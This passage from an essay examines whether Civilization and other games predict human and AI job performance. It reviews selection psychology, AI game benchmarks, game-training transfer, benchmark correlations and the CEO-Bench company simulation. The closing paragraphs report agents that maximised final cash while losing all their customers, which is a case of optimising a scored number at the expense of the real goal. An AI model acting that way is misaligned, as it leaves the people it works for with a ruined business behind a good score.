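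The students then took assessments that Business in the News describes as typical assessment-centre exercises. An *assessment centre* is a set of tasks, such as role-plays and planning exercises, in which observers rate how candidates behave. Students with high game scores did better on problem-solving and on organizing and planning than those with low scores. How players behaved in the game's chat was also related to their communication skills.

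The game seems to require both of these abilities, so the result is encouraging for people who see Civilization as a test of planning. But the participants were doing exercises rather than actual work. Mein-MMO's *Those who master the strategy game Civilization are also better managers* also points out, despite its headline, that the researchers don't say playing makes anyone a better manager.

The main limitation is the small sample. With 40 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A result of that size would have a 95% interval from 0 to 0.57, so the true relationship could be negligible or strong. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of this size would fail to detect it about three times in four. Any significant correlation would be at least 0.31, overstating the true one by more than half.

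Noise in the scores could have had the opposite effect, hiding part of a real relationship. Each student played only one of ten four-player matches, and a student with an aggressive neighbour may have scored badly for that reason alone. It's hard to know which error was larger. A study would need almost 200 players to reliably distinguish a true correlation of 0.2 from zero.

*Do Good Gamers Make Good Students?*, an earlier paper by Simons, Weinmann and colleagues (2015), doesn't add much. It reported that success at Civilization was related to academic performance among 40 business students, who may have been the same 40 as in the 2020 study. The researchers hoped to find out later whether the game predicts performance at work, but nobody seems to have published that comparison for Civilization or repeated the 2020 study with a larger group.

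### Games in hiring

There is more evidence about other games. In *Intelligence at play* (Simons, Wohlgenannt and colleagues, 2023), 103 students took a short intelligence test and played Job Simulator, a comic virtual-reality game about office life and other jobs. Those who finished the game sooner tended to score higher on the test. The researchers excluded anyone who had used virtual reality before, because performance in a game can be a weaker sign of intelligence once players know it well. On one account, this is because differences in intelligence matter most while people are learning to play, and speed and coordination matter more afterwards. The students in the Civilization study had a month to get past that early stage, although a game that complicated probably takes longer to become routine.

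*The Relationship Between Game-Related Assessment and Traditional Measures of Cognitive Ability* (2024) combined 52 samples totaling more than 6,100 adults. Game scores correlated at 0.30 with scores on ordinary ability tests, or 0.45 after correction for measurement error. Even after correction, the two kinds of score share only about a fifth of their variation, so games also measure other things, such as experience with a controller. Games designed to measure ability did no better than other games.

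There is little evidence on whether game scores predict job performance. *Game-related assessments for personnel selection* (Ramos-Villagrasa, Fernández-del-Río and Castro, 2022) reviewed 34 articles and found that most of the experiments used students. Only two compared game scores with job performance. Both used small samples of workers, and one relied on workers' ratings of themselves. In a third study, more than a thousand applicants played a business simulation, and those who did well also tended to do well in an assessment centre.

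Games added little to conventional tests. One game predicted academic performance, but it didn't improve the prediction from an ability test, although the test improved the prediction from the game. Ramos-Villagrasa and colleagues advise employers to use only games built for assessment, which would rule out Civilization. The best-supported advantage of games is that applicants like them and think better of the company, which is no reason to use them on AI agents.

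### What predicts performance at work

Personnel psychologists have compared ways to choose employees for about a century, so we can judge a game against their results. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, summarize their 2022 analysis of this research and update two of its estimates. The table shows how strongly several methods correlate with overall job performance, usually as supervisors rate it.

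| Method | Average correlation | One setting in ten falls below | Updated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview, with set questions | 0.42 | 0.18 | No change |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 0.23 | No change |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | No change |
| General ability test | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Assessment centre | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | No change |
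| Years of job experience | 0.07 | −0.07 | No change |

Even the best of these methods often ranks candidates wrongly. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.42 means that whichever of two candidates interviews better will be the better worker about 64% of the time. For the updated ability test, the figure is 57%.

An influential 1998 summary put work samples at 0.54 and ability tests at 0.51. Much of the difference between these figures and the newer ones comes from a correction for how companies hire. Companies tend to hire people who did well on their tests, so employees vary less than applicants, and a correlation among employees understates how well the test works. Researchers raised their estimates to allow for this. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, most of whom had not been hired on the basis of the test, and for them the correction was far too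 large. The updated figure for ability tests comes from 113 studies from this century. One suggested reason for the drop is that jobs now involve more teamwork, which depends less on general ability.

Methods tied to a particular job, such as work samples, usually predict performance better than measures of general traits. Psychologists call the job-specific methods *samples* and the general measures *signs*. A writing exercise for a journalist is a sample of the work, while a test of abstract reasoning is a sign of an ability that may help with it. Civilization is a sign for almost any job. Signs are still useful when applicants have no experience of the job or when an employer has to screen thousands of them quickly, but a company considering an AI agent to handle customer accounts can test it on some of those accounts.

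These figures also show how little the 2020 study implies about work. Suppose that Civilization correlates at 0.5 with the assessment exercises, and that the exercises correlate at 0.33 with job performance. If the game were related to the job only through what the exercises measure, its correlation with job performance would be 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.17, slightly less than that of an unstructured interview. But the game might also reflect other things that help or hurt at work. Two correlations, *a* and *b*, limit the third only to this range:

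a × b ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here that is anything from −0.65 to 0.98. Only a study that measures both the game and the job can narrow it.

### Running an invented company

Such studies exist for simulated worlds that psychologists built themselves. In the early 1980s, Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues in Germany had people act as mayor of Lohhausen, an invented small town, for ten simulated years. The mayor controlled the local factory, housing and taxes, and every decision had side effects. Early results suggested that intelligence tests barely predicted who would govern well, so some psychologists thought they had found a separate ability. German researchers did much of the later work, according to *Overemphasized “g”*, and came to call such tasks *complex problem solving*.

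In the Tailorshop, a smaller simulation of the same kind, the player spends 12 simulated months running a company that makes and sells shirts, adjusting things like the number of workers and the advertising budget. The player can see 21 of the 24 variables and directly change 12, but can influence others, such as demand, only indirectly. The Tailorshop is more like Civilization than an intelligence test is, because each month's decisions affect the next month and the player doesn't know exactly how the variables affect one another.

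In *Measuring Performance in Dynamic Decision Making*, Danner, Hagemann and colleagues (2011) had 158 employees of companies around Heidelberg play the Tailorshop business simulation, and asked their supervisors to rate their work. They compared two scores from the same sessions. One was the total growth in the company's value, which players were told to maximize. The other was the number of months after the first in which the value rose.

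| Score | Correlation with supervisors' ratings | Correlation with a reasoning test | Correlation with income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total growth | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Months of growth | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Months of growth therefore predicted supervisors' ratings about as well as an unstructured interview does, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.34. The link remained, at 0.22, when the researchers allowed for reasoning ability. This is the best evidence that a simulated world can measure something useful about workers that a reasoning test doesn't. But the reasoning test had no relationship with the ratings in this group (−0.03), although ability tests usually have some, so the simulation was compared with an unusually weak predictor.

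The two scores, total growth and the number of good months, correlated at only 0.13. Part of the reason may be that a few players made or lost enormous sums, which affected total growth much more than the number of good months. Players also differed in strategy. Someone who invests heavily at first may have several bad months and then grow quickly, and counting good months penalizes this patience. The number of good months was therefore the worse measure of long-term planning, even though it best predicted supervisors' opinions. Anyone who uses Civilization to predict performance at work will also have to choose a score, and would need to test several against real results.

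A larger study, *The Incremental Contribution of Complex Problem-Solving Skills* (2019), tested 671 employees in several countries. After allowing for general ability and education, complex problem solving explained a further 7% of the variation in job complexity and 3% of the variation in salary, but none of the variation in seniority. This suggests that complex problem-solving tasks measure something beyond general ability. The result doesn't show that better problem solvers do the same job better, and some of them may have acquired the skill by doing complex work.

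### Revealing an ability and training it

A game can reveal an ability without improving it. Being on a good basketball team is evidence that someone is tall, but playing basketball doesn't make people taller. An employer who uses a game to choose staff only needs it to reveal an ability, but a school that teaches chess to improve pupils' mathematics needs evidence that learning chess has that effect.

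Chess seems to attract people with high general ability more than it raises that ability. *Video game training does not enhance cognitive ability* (Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet, 2018) describes research in which chess players did better than other people on tests of general ability, even after allowing for education. Chess lessons also appeared to help children slightly with school and ability tests, but almost all the studies compared the chess group with children who did nothing special. Pupils may improve because they get a new activity and extra attention, so a fair comparison needs an *active control group*, which does something equally engaging. In studies of music lessons and memory training that included such groups, the benefits for general ability almost disappeared.

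People can become very good at one task without getting better at others that look almost the same. In one experiment, a student practised repeating strings of digits for 44 weeks. The number he could remember rose from seven to 82, but his memory for consonants didn't improve.

Sala and colleagues then asked whether video games are an exception. Across 310 results, video game skill had a correlation of 0.07 with cognitive ability. The correlation was 0.03 when researchers measured skill by hours of play and 0.16 when they used game scores, which suggests that ability is more closely related to how well people play than to how much they play. Across 359 results from training experiments, they found that video game training had little or no effect on cognitive ability.

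The correlation of 0.16 is well below the 0.30 in the 2024 analysis. The earlier analysis includes many narrow tests, such as tests of visual attention, while the 2024 analysis included games built for assessment and found stronger relationships where researchers had measured ability with several tests. Neither analysis is about strategy games in particular, so the correlation for Civilization could be closer to either figure.

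Experiments with strategy games have had mixed results. Older adults who played Rise of Nations, a real-time empire-building game, improved on some tests of memory and task switching, but a later study of a similar game found no gains in memory, spatial ability or reasoning. Reviews of video games in general are more positive. Bediou (2017) found that action games improve some cognitive skills, but the effects were about 30% larger in published studies than in published and unpublished studies combined. EMJ's *Video Games Linked to Better Cognitive Ability* reports a 2026 analysis that found a small positive link, though much of it came from studies that can't separate cause from effect. On balance, the evidence favours those who doubt that games improve general cognition. Sala and Gobet's wider review, *Cognitive Training Does Not Enhance General Cognition*, found the same minimal effect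 for every kind of training it examined.

### Why people are a poor guide to AI models

People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on very different ones, and psychologists explain this by a general ability that all the tasks draw on. This ability probably accounts for much of the link between games and work. A student who learns Civilization quickly is likely to learn a new accounting system quickly too, even though the two have little in common.

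The inference works because the students had roughly similar amounts of practice. An AI developer can give a model millions of games, or none. Suppose that a score is the sum of general ability, which varies by one unit between players, and game-specific practice, which varies by *s* units independently of ability. Then:

correlation between score and general ability = 1 / √(1 + s²)

If practice varies half as much as ability, as it might among students who had the same month to learn, the correlation between game scores and ability is 0.89. If it varies twice as much, as it might among models with very different training, the correlation is 0.45. If performance in a job correlates at 0.5 with general ability, and not at all with practice at the game, it would correlate at about 0.45 with the students' scores but only 0.22 with the models'. These numbers are invented, but greater variation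 in practice would make scores a weaker predictor of job performance. Ataraxos, for example, beat a champion at Stratego after vast amounts of practice, but that practice didn't prepare it to run a warehouse.

Employers can also take much more for granted with people than with AI models. Any business student who can finish a game of Civilization can also read a calendar, remember what a colleague said that morning and notice that a customer is shouting. The studies of games and jobs didn't need to test for these abilities because nearly all the participants had them. A student also has the same memory in the game and at the office, but a model may plan well in the game and still lose track of an instruction from an hour ago, especially when it moves to a harness that stores less of the conversation.

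If a game reveals most about people while they are still learning it, researchers should probably test how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar game rather than how well it plays a famous one. Epoch AI tries to do this with Earthborne Rangers.

The research on training people gives developers reason to doubt that training models on Civilization would make them better at work, but it can't settle the question, because models don't learn as people do. Training on a mass of text has also given them a wider range of skills than any person gets from reading. To test whether Civilization improves a model's work, a developer would also need to train a second copy on something else with the same amount of computing, for the same reason that a study of chess lessons needs an active control group.

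## Whether AI models' game scores predict anything else

Researchers have compared AI models' scores on puzzles, arcade games and word games with the same models' scores on other tests. This is the direct way to learn what a game score reveals about a model, which research on people can't settle. Several teams have also trained models on games to see whether they improve at anything else. Nobody seems to have compared models' results in Civilization with their results on work tasks.

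### Six small games and 20 benchmarks

*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six well-known games. Four are puzzles (Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush and Sokoban). In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The other two are Super Mario Bros and Ace Attorney, a courtroom mystery. None resembles Civilization, because the player doesn't build an economy or face rivals with plans of their own.

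Without help, the models beat random play in only 60% of game runs. With a harness that described the board in text and reminded them of their earlier moves, they beat it in 87%.

To find out what the games measure, the researchers compared eight of the models on 20 other benchmarks. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes a linear regression that predicts each model's rank in a game from its ranks in five subjects:

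rank in game = w₁ × language + w₂ × physics + w₃ × vision + w₄ × mathematics + w₅ × coding + constant

| Game | Subjects with the largest weights | Correlation between predicted and actual rank |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Coding (2.2), mathematics (2.2) | 0.93 |
| Candy Crush | Physics (3.4), coding (2.5) | 0.86 |
| Ace Attorney | Language (3.4), mathematics (2.4) | 0.85 |
| Tetris | Coding (2.2), mathematics (2.0) | 0.83 |
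| Super Mario Bros | Physics (1.9), mathematics (0.6) | 0.30 |
| 2048 | Mathematics (1.9), physics (0.3) | 0.25 |

The researchers conclude that mathematics and coding drive the rankings in games that need long planning, such as Sokoban, Tetris and 2048. The correlations are high, but the regression fits six numbers to only eight models. An ordinary regression with five random predictors and eight models would produce a correlation of about 0.85 on average. None of the published weights is negative, so the researchers may have ruled out negative weights. That would make a good fit by chance less likely, but a correlation of 0.83 is still weak evidence here.

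The weights also depend on which subjects the regression includes. When the researchers replaced language and physics with factual knowledge and puzzles, the fit for Tetris improved to 0.94, but almost all the weight went to puzzles and the weight on mathematics fell to 0.005.

A simpler explanation for the Sokoban result is that three of the eight models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick) don't reason at length before they answer. All three scored zero at Sokoban, even with the harness, while the other five scored between 2.3 and 8. Any benchmark that rewards long reasoning would therefore rank the models similarly.

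Memory may explain part of the Ace Attorney result. Across 11 models, those that could reproduce the game's script more closely also scored higher (r = 0.77). The researchers then changed the names, paraphrased the text and told models to forget what they knew about the game, and report that the correlation disappeared. In the six models they retested, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62, which is still well above zero, though no longer statistically significant with so few models.

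### Word games and tests of mental ability

In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) compared games with tests of particular abilities. They tested eight freely available models on two large question-and-answer benchmarks, a set of word games such as Taboo and Wordle, and 11 tests of abilities such as working memory, planning and emotional intelligence.

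The games distinguished similar models better than the question-and-answer benchmarks did. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, did about equally well on the benchmarks but very differently in some of the games. The games may measure something the benchmarks miss, but a quirk in how one model follows a game's instructions could also explain the difference.

Logical and causal reasoning correlated with both the games and the question-and-answer benchmarks. Working memory correlated significantly only with the games, while planning was more closely related to the benchmarks. But Taboo doesn't take much planning, so the planning result has little bearing on strategy games.

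The sample is also too small for such fine distinctions. With eight models, the rank correlation the researchers used (Kendall's τ) has to reach about 0.64 to be significant, so a correlation that is significant for games but not for benchmarks may be nearly the same size in both. They also compared 11 abilities with two kinds of score, so some differences would appear by chance. Momentè and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative.

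### Training a model on games

Training a model on a game and then testing it on other tasks can show whether skill at the game helps with anything else, which correlations can't. Psychologists use the same coaching check on tests for people. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on simplified versions of Sokoban and Tetris. They then tested it on Blocksworld, a classic planning problem about stacking blocks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that matches a description. The figures are success rates in percent.

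| Test | Untrained | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, small board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in sentences | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, shown as a list | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, shown as a table | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
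| Writing database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on Sokoban nearly tripled a model's success rate in an online shop, which looks like good evidence that practice at a game helps with more practical tasks. The researchers say that skills from such games can improve real-world decision-making.

But the wording of the instructions mattered more than the training. All the figures above come from tests in which the model had to write out its thoughts before acting. Removing this requirement raised the untrained model's success rate in WebShop from 7.0% to 37.9%. Two versions trained on Sokoban scored 43.8% and 41.8% without it. With 256 test cases, even the larger gain over the untrained model could easily be luck (p is about 0.17). The untrained model also solved 21.1% of Sokoban puzzles without the requirement, about as many as the versions trained on Sokoban (24.6% and 19.5%).

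The gains in Blocksworld are more convincing. The trained model did much better on both the list and table versions than the untrained model did on either. In their conference slides for *Lmgame Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues use this result to argue that the model learned more than how to format its answers.

It isn't clear that the model learned to plan, though. The three versions of Blocksworld contain the same puzzles, so a better planner should also do better when the puzzle is written in sentences. The model trained on Sokoban didn't do better on that version when it wrote out its thoughts. When it didn't write them out, its score rose from 34.0% to 44.9%, still far below the untrained model's score with written thoughts. Sokoban and Tetris both present the board as a grid of symbols, so some of the gain probably came from learning to read such layouts.

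The training didn't help with school mathematics, and the model's score on writing database queries fell from 25.0% to 17.5%, a drop just large enough that it probably isn't luck. Researchers who train models on games should therefore check for losses as well as gains. *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025) does this by testing general knowledge, mathematics and coding before and after the training.

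Other experiments have found that models trained on games improve at mathematics. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained models on the output of a search program that ranks the possible moves in a game. One small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, won 15% of unfamiliar games before this training and 45% after it, and its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The effect varied between models. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports that a model trained on simple arcade games such as Snake improved at Atari games it had not seen and at mathematics questions with pictures. *Stratagem* (2026) had models learn by playing against themselves and reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and writing code.

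These results may differ from those of Hu and colleagues because the starting models were different. Qwen3-4B-Base had not been trained to follow instructions, so almost any practice at working through a problem might help it. The model trained on Sokoban could already follow instructions and solved 89.5% of the school mathematics problems, which left little room to improve.

A starting score that is too low can also exaggerate a gain. *SPIRAL* (2025), another experiment with models that play against themselves, reports starting scores for a DeepSeek model on two mathematics tests. Hu and colleagues criticize these scores in their slides because they are much lower than DeepSeek's own figures.

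Some results show almost no transfer between games. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) trained an agent on Sokoban, tested it on FrozenLake, another small grid game, and concluded that carrying skills from one game to another is difficult. Those two games are much more alike than Civilization and managing customer accounts.

Overall, the evidence suggests that training small models on games can improve some of their other abilities, mostly on tests with clear rules and checkable answers. It doesn't show an effect on work resembling a job. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that researchers mostly test trained agents on tasks similar to those used in training, and *GIFT* (2026) criticizes earlier work for using too few kinds of game.

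### Why almost any two benchmarks agree

Even a correlation of 0.7 between models' Civilization scores and their performance at work would not be strong support for the game as a test of work, because benchmarks that have little in common often correlate about as strongly. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks that had at least five tested models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds.

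A general mental ability could explain such a pattern in people, but in AI models much of it comes from progress over time, since newer models do better at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns about this and gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark.

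A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that, among models released at the same time, skill at Civilization and skill at work have no relationship at all. Newer models are better at both, however, and differences in release date spread the scores *d* times as widely as everything else does. Then:

correlation between game and work = d² / (d² + 1)

If *d* is 1.5, the correlation is 0.69. A researcher who compared models from several years could therefore report a strong correlation, even though game scores would not help a company choose between three models released this autumn.

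Testing only models of similar age avoids this problem, but scores are less reliable at telling similar models apart, which makes a real relationship harder to see. A low correlation among five current models therefore wouldn't show that the game is useless as a test.

### The test a game has to pass

A company can already compare models' overall capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. According to Epoch AI, the index is meant to measure a broad ability that is useful for many tasks, much as an IQ test does. The index is free, while a set of Civilization games can cost thousands of dollars. As a predictor of work, the games are worth that cost only if they add information the index doesn't provide.

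The usual way to check is a *partial correlation*, which measures how closely two scores are related once a third has been taken into account:

partial r = (r_GW − r_GI × r_WI) / √((1 − r_GI²)(1 − r_WI²))

Suppose game scores correlate at 0.70 with work performance and 0.85 with the index, and the index correlates at 0.80 with work performance. The partial correlation between the game and work, controlling for the index, is then (0.70 − 0.68) / 0.316, or about 0.06, so the game adds almost nothing to the index as a predictor of work. If the game correlated at 0.80 with work instead, the partial correlation would be 0.38 and the game would be useful.

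Single benchmarks rarely pass this kind of test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a reader's notes on an Epoch AI paper, describes an attempt to predict METR's time horizons from one benchmark at a time. The typical benchmark explained 62% of the variation, less than the combined index. The benchmarks that did better shared at most 13 models with METR's data, so their advantage was probably noise.

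Some evidence suggests that a strategy game might measure something beyond general capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the fewest underlying factors that can explain models' scores. One factor, which resembles general capability, accounts for about half of the variation. A much weaker second factor is higher for models that do well at using computers and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. Two of the tests that count most towards it are The Agent Company, which simulates office work, and a test based on Factorio, a game about building automated factories.

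Factorio is closer to Civilization than Sokoban is, since the player has to gather resources and invest them in production. Factorio scores are also linked to scores on simulated office work, apart from general capability, and this is the most encouraging result for using strategy games as a proxy for work. But the second factor, which captures this link, is only borderline significant, and many models hadn't taken every test, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from those of similar models. The five models that score highest on this factor are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so the factor may mostly reflect what one company chose to train its models to do.

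The post offers two explanations for the general factor. A single deep ability may make models better at everything, or many separate abilities may improve together only because developers work on all of them. If the second explanation is right, a game could predict performance at work this year and stop doing so next year, after a developer trains heavily on games or stops training on office tasks.

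The evidence from chess is weaker. *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, groups 27 benchmarks by how similarly models perform on them. Chess puzzles were grouped with tests of professional tasks, software repair and command-line work. The post suggests that all of these need several steps of reasoning. It also notes that, for many pairs of benchmarks, few models have taken both, and the same method groups a geography guessing game with competition mathematics, which may be noise.

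A low correlation with other benchmarks is also hard to interpret. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes a test in which models explore interactive worlds and answer questions about how those worlds work. One part measures whether a model notices that a world's rules have changed. Scores on this part had weak or negative correlations with benchmarks in software, science and mathematics. The researchers think it measures a skill that the other benchmarks miss, and noticing change is useful at work. But a test that measured nothing would produce the same pattern, so only a comparison with performance at work could show whether they are right.

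### When a ranking changes on the next test

Even a small change in the tasks can alter a ranking. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that leaderboards should rank agents partly by how well their rankings hold up on tasks not on the leaderboard, which they call *predictive validity*. Their main example is a competition in which 149 teams registered to build agents for industrial maintenance. The organizers scored the entries on a public set of tasks and then a hidden one. In the track that tested how well agents carried out a plan, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was −0.13.

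The figure is real, but it can't show whether a ranking of different models would hold up. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) explain in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* that every team had to use the same model, Llama-3-70B, so the ranking compares the software that teams wrote around it.

The correlation is also very uncertain. It comes from 13 teams, with an interval from about −0.64 to +0.45, and each set had only 11 tasks. A team that would pass 55% of such tasks in the long run would typically score about 15 percentage points above or below that on any 11 of them. The leading team on the public set passed eight tasks there and five on the hidden set, so its fall from 72.73% to 45.45% was a difference of only three tasks. The competition report concludes that public scores carry no signal about hidden ones, which is too strong for so little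 data. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* more cautiously calls the result "suggestive only".

In the other track, where teams improved how the agent planned, the correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams. This is better evidence and shows that rankings partly carried over to the hidden tasks, although average scores fell by 11.3 points.

Agents' performance can also differ sharply between similar jobs. In one study that *Beyond Static Leaderboards* describes, agents passed 84.1% of maintenance tasks involving bearings but only 42.7% of tasks in the same format involving motors. A company would need to know about such a drop even if the same agent did best on both.

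Each of these comparisons is within one benchmark or one industry. The paper states that it has no data linking its rankings to results in real use, such as how often human operators overrule an agent. So "predictive validity" here, as in the Civilization V study, doesn't mean that scores predict job performance.

### The missing study

No published study appears to have correlated models' results in Civilization with their results at work. The closest is *CivWorldBench*, which compares models' scores at forecasting events in Freeciv worlds with public leaderboards for forecasting real events. Each comparison includes only four to six models, and an index of general capability also correlates with those leaderboards. Forecasting events in a game is also a different skill from playing it.

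Robotics researchers have checked simulators by testing the same control programs in simulation and on real robots, and found that the scores correlate. A similar study of Civilization would need models released within about a year of one another, from as many companies as possible. Each model would play enough games for its score to settle and do the same set of real tasks, such as maintaining software or handling customer accounts, with people judging the work. The researchers would also need an index of general capability that leaves out both the game and the work tasks, since an index that included the work results would have an unfair advantage over the game score in predicting them.

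They would then test whether the game improves predictions of work beyond what the index provides. The number of models they need depends on how much the game adds. For an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation at the usual 5% level, it is roughly:

number of models = (2.80 / z)² + 4

where z is the Fisher transformation of the partial correlation, and the 4 allows for the index.

| True partial correlation | Models needed |
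|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 48 |
| 0.3 | 86 |
| 0.2 | 195 |

These numbers are optimistic because they don't account for noise or the similarity between models from the same company. Noise is a bigger problem than usual because controlling for general capability removes much of the real difference between models but none of the noise. If noise reduced a true partial correlation of 0.5 to 0.37, the study would need about 55 models instead of 30.

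The Civilization V study tested seven models and the Civilization VI study tested four. Running 60 games for each of 48 models would cost between about $91,000 and $660,000 at the Civilization VI study's prices, not including the cost of the work tasks or of people to judge them. Finding 48 models of similar age that can finish a game might be harder than raising the money. Researchers could include older models and adjust for release date, but then much of the result would depend on how well the adjustment worked.

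## Simulated companies and samples of real work

Researchers have built tests that look much more like a job than Civilization does, so a company choosing an agent doesn't have to wait for a study linking the game to work. In some of these tests, the agent runs a simulated company, and in others it does assignments that professionals have already been paid to do.

### A software company for 500 days

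In CEO-Bench, by Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the Civilization V study), an agent runs NovaMind, an invented firm that sells software subscriptions. The firm starts with $1 million and no customers. The score is the cash left after 500 simulated days, and a run ends early if the firm goes bankrupt.

The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertisements and negotiating with large clients. It also has a database of 19 tables covering orders, payments, support tickets and so on. It writes short programs to combine the tools and data, for example to find every customer whose subscription renews next week and offer some of them a discount. At the start of each simulated week, the harness clears the agent's history, so the agent keeps only its instructions and what it wrote in a memory file.

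Customers follow rules that the agent can't see. Each has a budget and a minimum standard of quality that rises with the price:

surplus = perceived quality − quality the customer requires at that price

When a subscription comes up for renewal, the customer picks the affordable plan with the largest surplus, or cancels if every surplus is negative. Suppose a customer pays $25 a month for a product that is slightly better than they require at that price. If the agent raises the price to $30, the customer may cancel, but only at the next renewal. By then the agent may have changed several other things, and it has to work out from the cancellation records which change made customers cancel.

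Competitors also respond to what the agent does. When one of them improves its product, customers everywhere start to expect more:

rise in expectations = the larger of a random jump and *u* × the agent's general improvements that rivals haven't yet matched

Here *u* is a random number between 0.2 and 0.5. If the agent is 10 points ahead and *u* is 0.3, expectations rise by at least three points. Improvements aimed at one group of customers raise expectations only in that group, so their advantage lasts longer. Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on such improvements, and Grok 4.20 spent 11%.

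One objection to Civilization as a test of planning is that players can look up what an investment will bring. Under CEO-Bench's rules, an agent has to estimate this from messy data. Investments in CEO-Bench also take a long time to pay off. In Fable 5's best run, the company's cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 and later grew to $12.6 million, so the run would have looked like a failure after the first month.

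### A simple program beat every model

Chen and colleagues had 16 models run the company three times each. The table shows some of the results from the current version of their paper.

| Player | Bankruptcies in three runs | Cash after the best run | Model fees for the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | Not applicable | $15.8 million | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.6 million | $265 |
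| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.3 million | $153 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.4 million | $348 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,000 | $154 |

The program at the top uses no language model. It sets prices once, spends fixed amounts on advertising and development for a single group of customers, and adjusts its computing capacity to match usage. It does no market research and never negotiates.

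The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. The researchers tried 24 versions of the program on the same random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's chance events) as the models' runs, and reported the best one. The program also advertises on whichever channel the simulator's table lists as best for its customers, while an agent has to discover which channel is best.

The program's result still weakens the case for CEO-Bench as a test of adaptation. If a plan that hardly changes in 500 days beats every model, a better score might reflect a lucky early choice of price and customers. Far better strategies may exist, since Chen and colleagues put the most a company could earn at roughly $2.2 billion. But they reached that figure by assuming that the company wins and keeps practically every possible customer, then cutting the total by about half to allow for friction, and no run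 has come close to it.

Ranking models by their best run also favours those that take big risks. An agent that goes bankrupt two times in three has about a 70% chance of surviving at least one of three independent runs (1 − (2/3)³). GPT-5.6 Sol came second among the models this way, while Qwen 3.7 Max survived every run but lost money. An owner gets only one run, so Sol's $11.3 million overstates what they could expect.

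The results have also changed greatly between versions. In June, The Decoder reported best runs of $47.2 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5, all better than the program. In the current version, the same three models finished with $12.6 million, $2.4 million and $33,000, while the program's figure is unchanged. Luck may explain part of this, since each figure is the best of only three runs. Also, in the June runs, some of Fable 5's requests went to Opus 4.8 instead.

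As in Civilization V, the harness made a large difference. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than in the researchers' own minimal harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex than in the minimal harness. Both commercial programs are for writing software, and the agents took far fewer actions per simulated day in them.

Chen and colleagues also measured what agents did during the simulation. Each week they asked the agent to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. Early in the simulation, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three weaker models. Those two models also spent more of their advertising money on the best channel than the 20% that random choice would give, and used "if" more often in their notes, which the researchers treat as a sign of planning. Counting "if" is a crude measure, and stronger models would probably beat weaker ones on almost any measure. But the forecasts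 are a good idea, and Civilization researchers could do the same by asking an agent on turn 100 how many cities it will have on turn 140, then checking.

### What an invented company still leaves out

A simulated company has customers, prices and cash, which Civilization lacks, and an agent that analyses subscription records in CEO-Bench does work that real analysts do. But the company is still a game with designed rules. Large clients, for example, negotiate by a formula in which each counter-offer moves closer to the highest price the client would accept, until the client stops replying. Real buyers may take offence, or sign with a rival because they like the salesperson.

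The goal is also a single number, measured on a known date. GPT-5.6 Sol had let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420, and Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers by the middle of its best run. An owner might be pleased to have $11 million in the bank, but would no longer have a business. Much as in Civilization, an agent can do well by neglecting anything that won't improve that number before the end.

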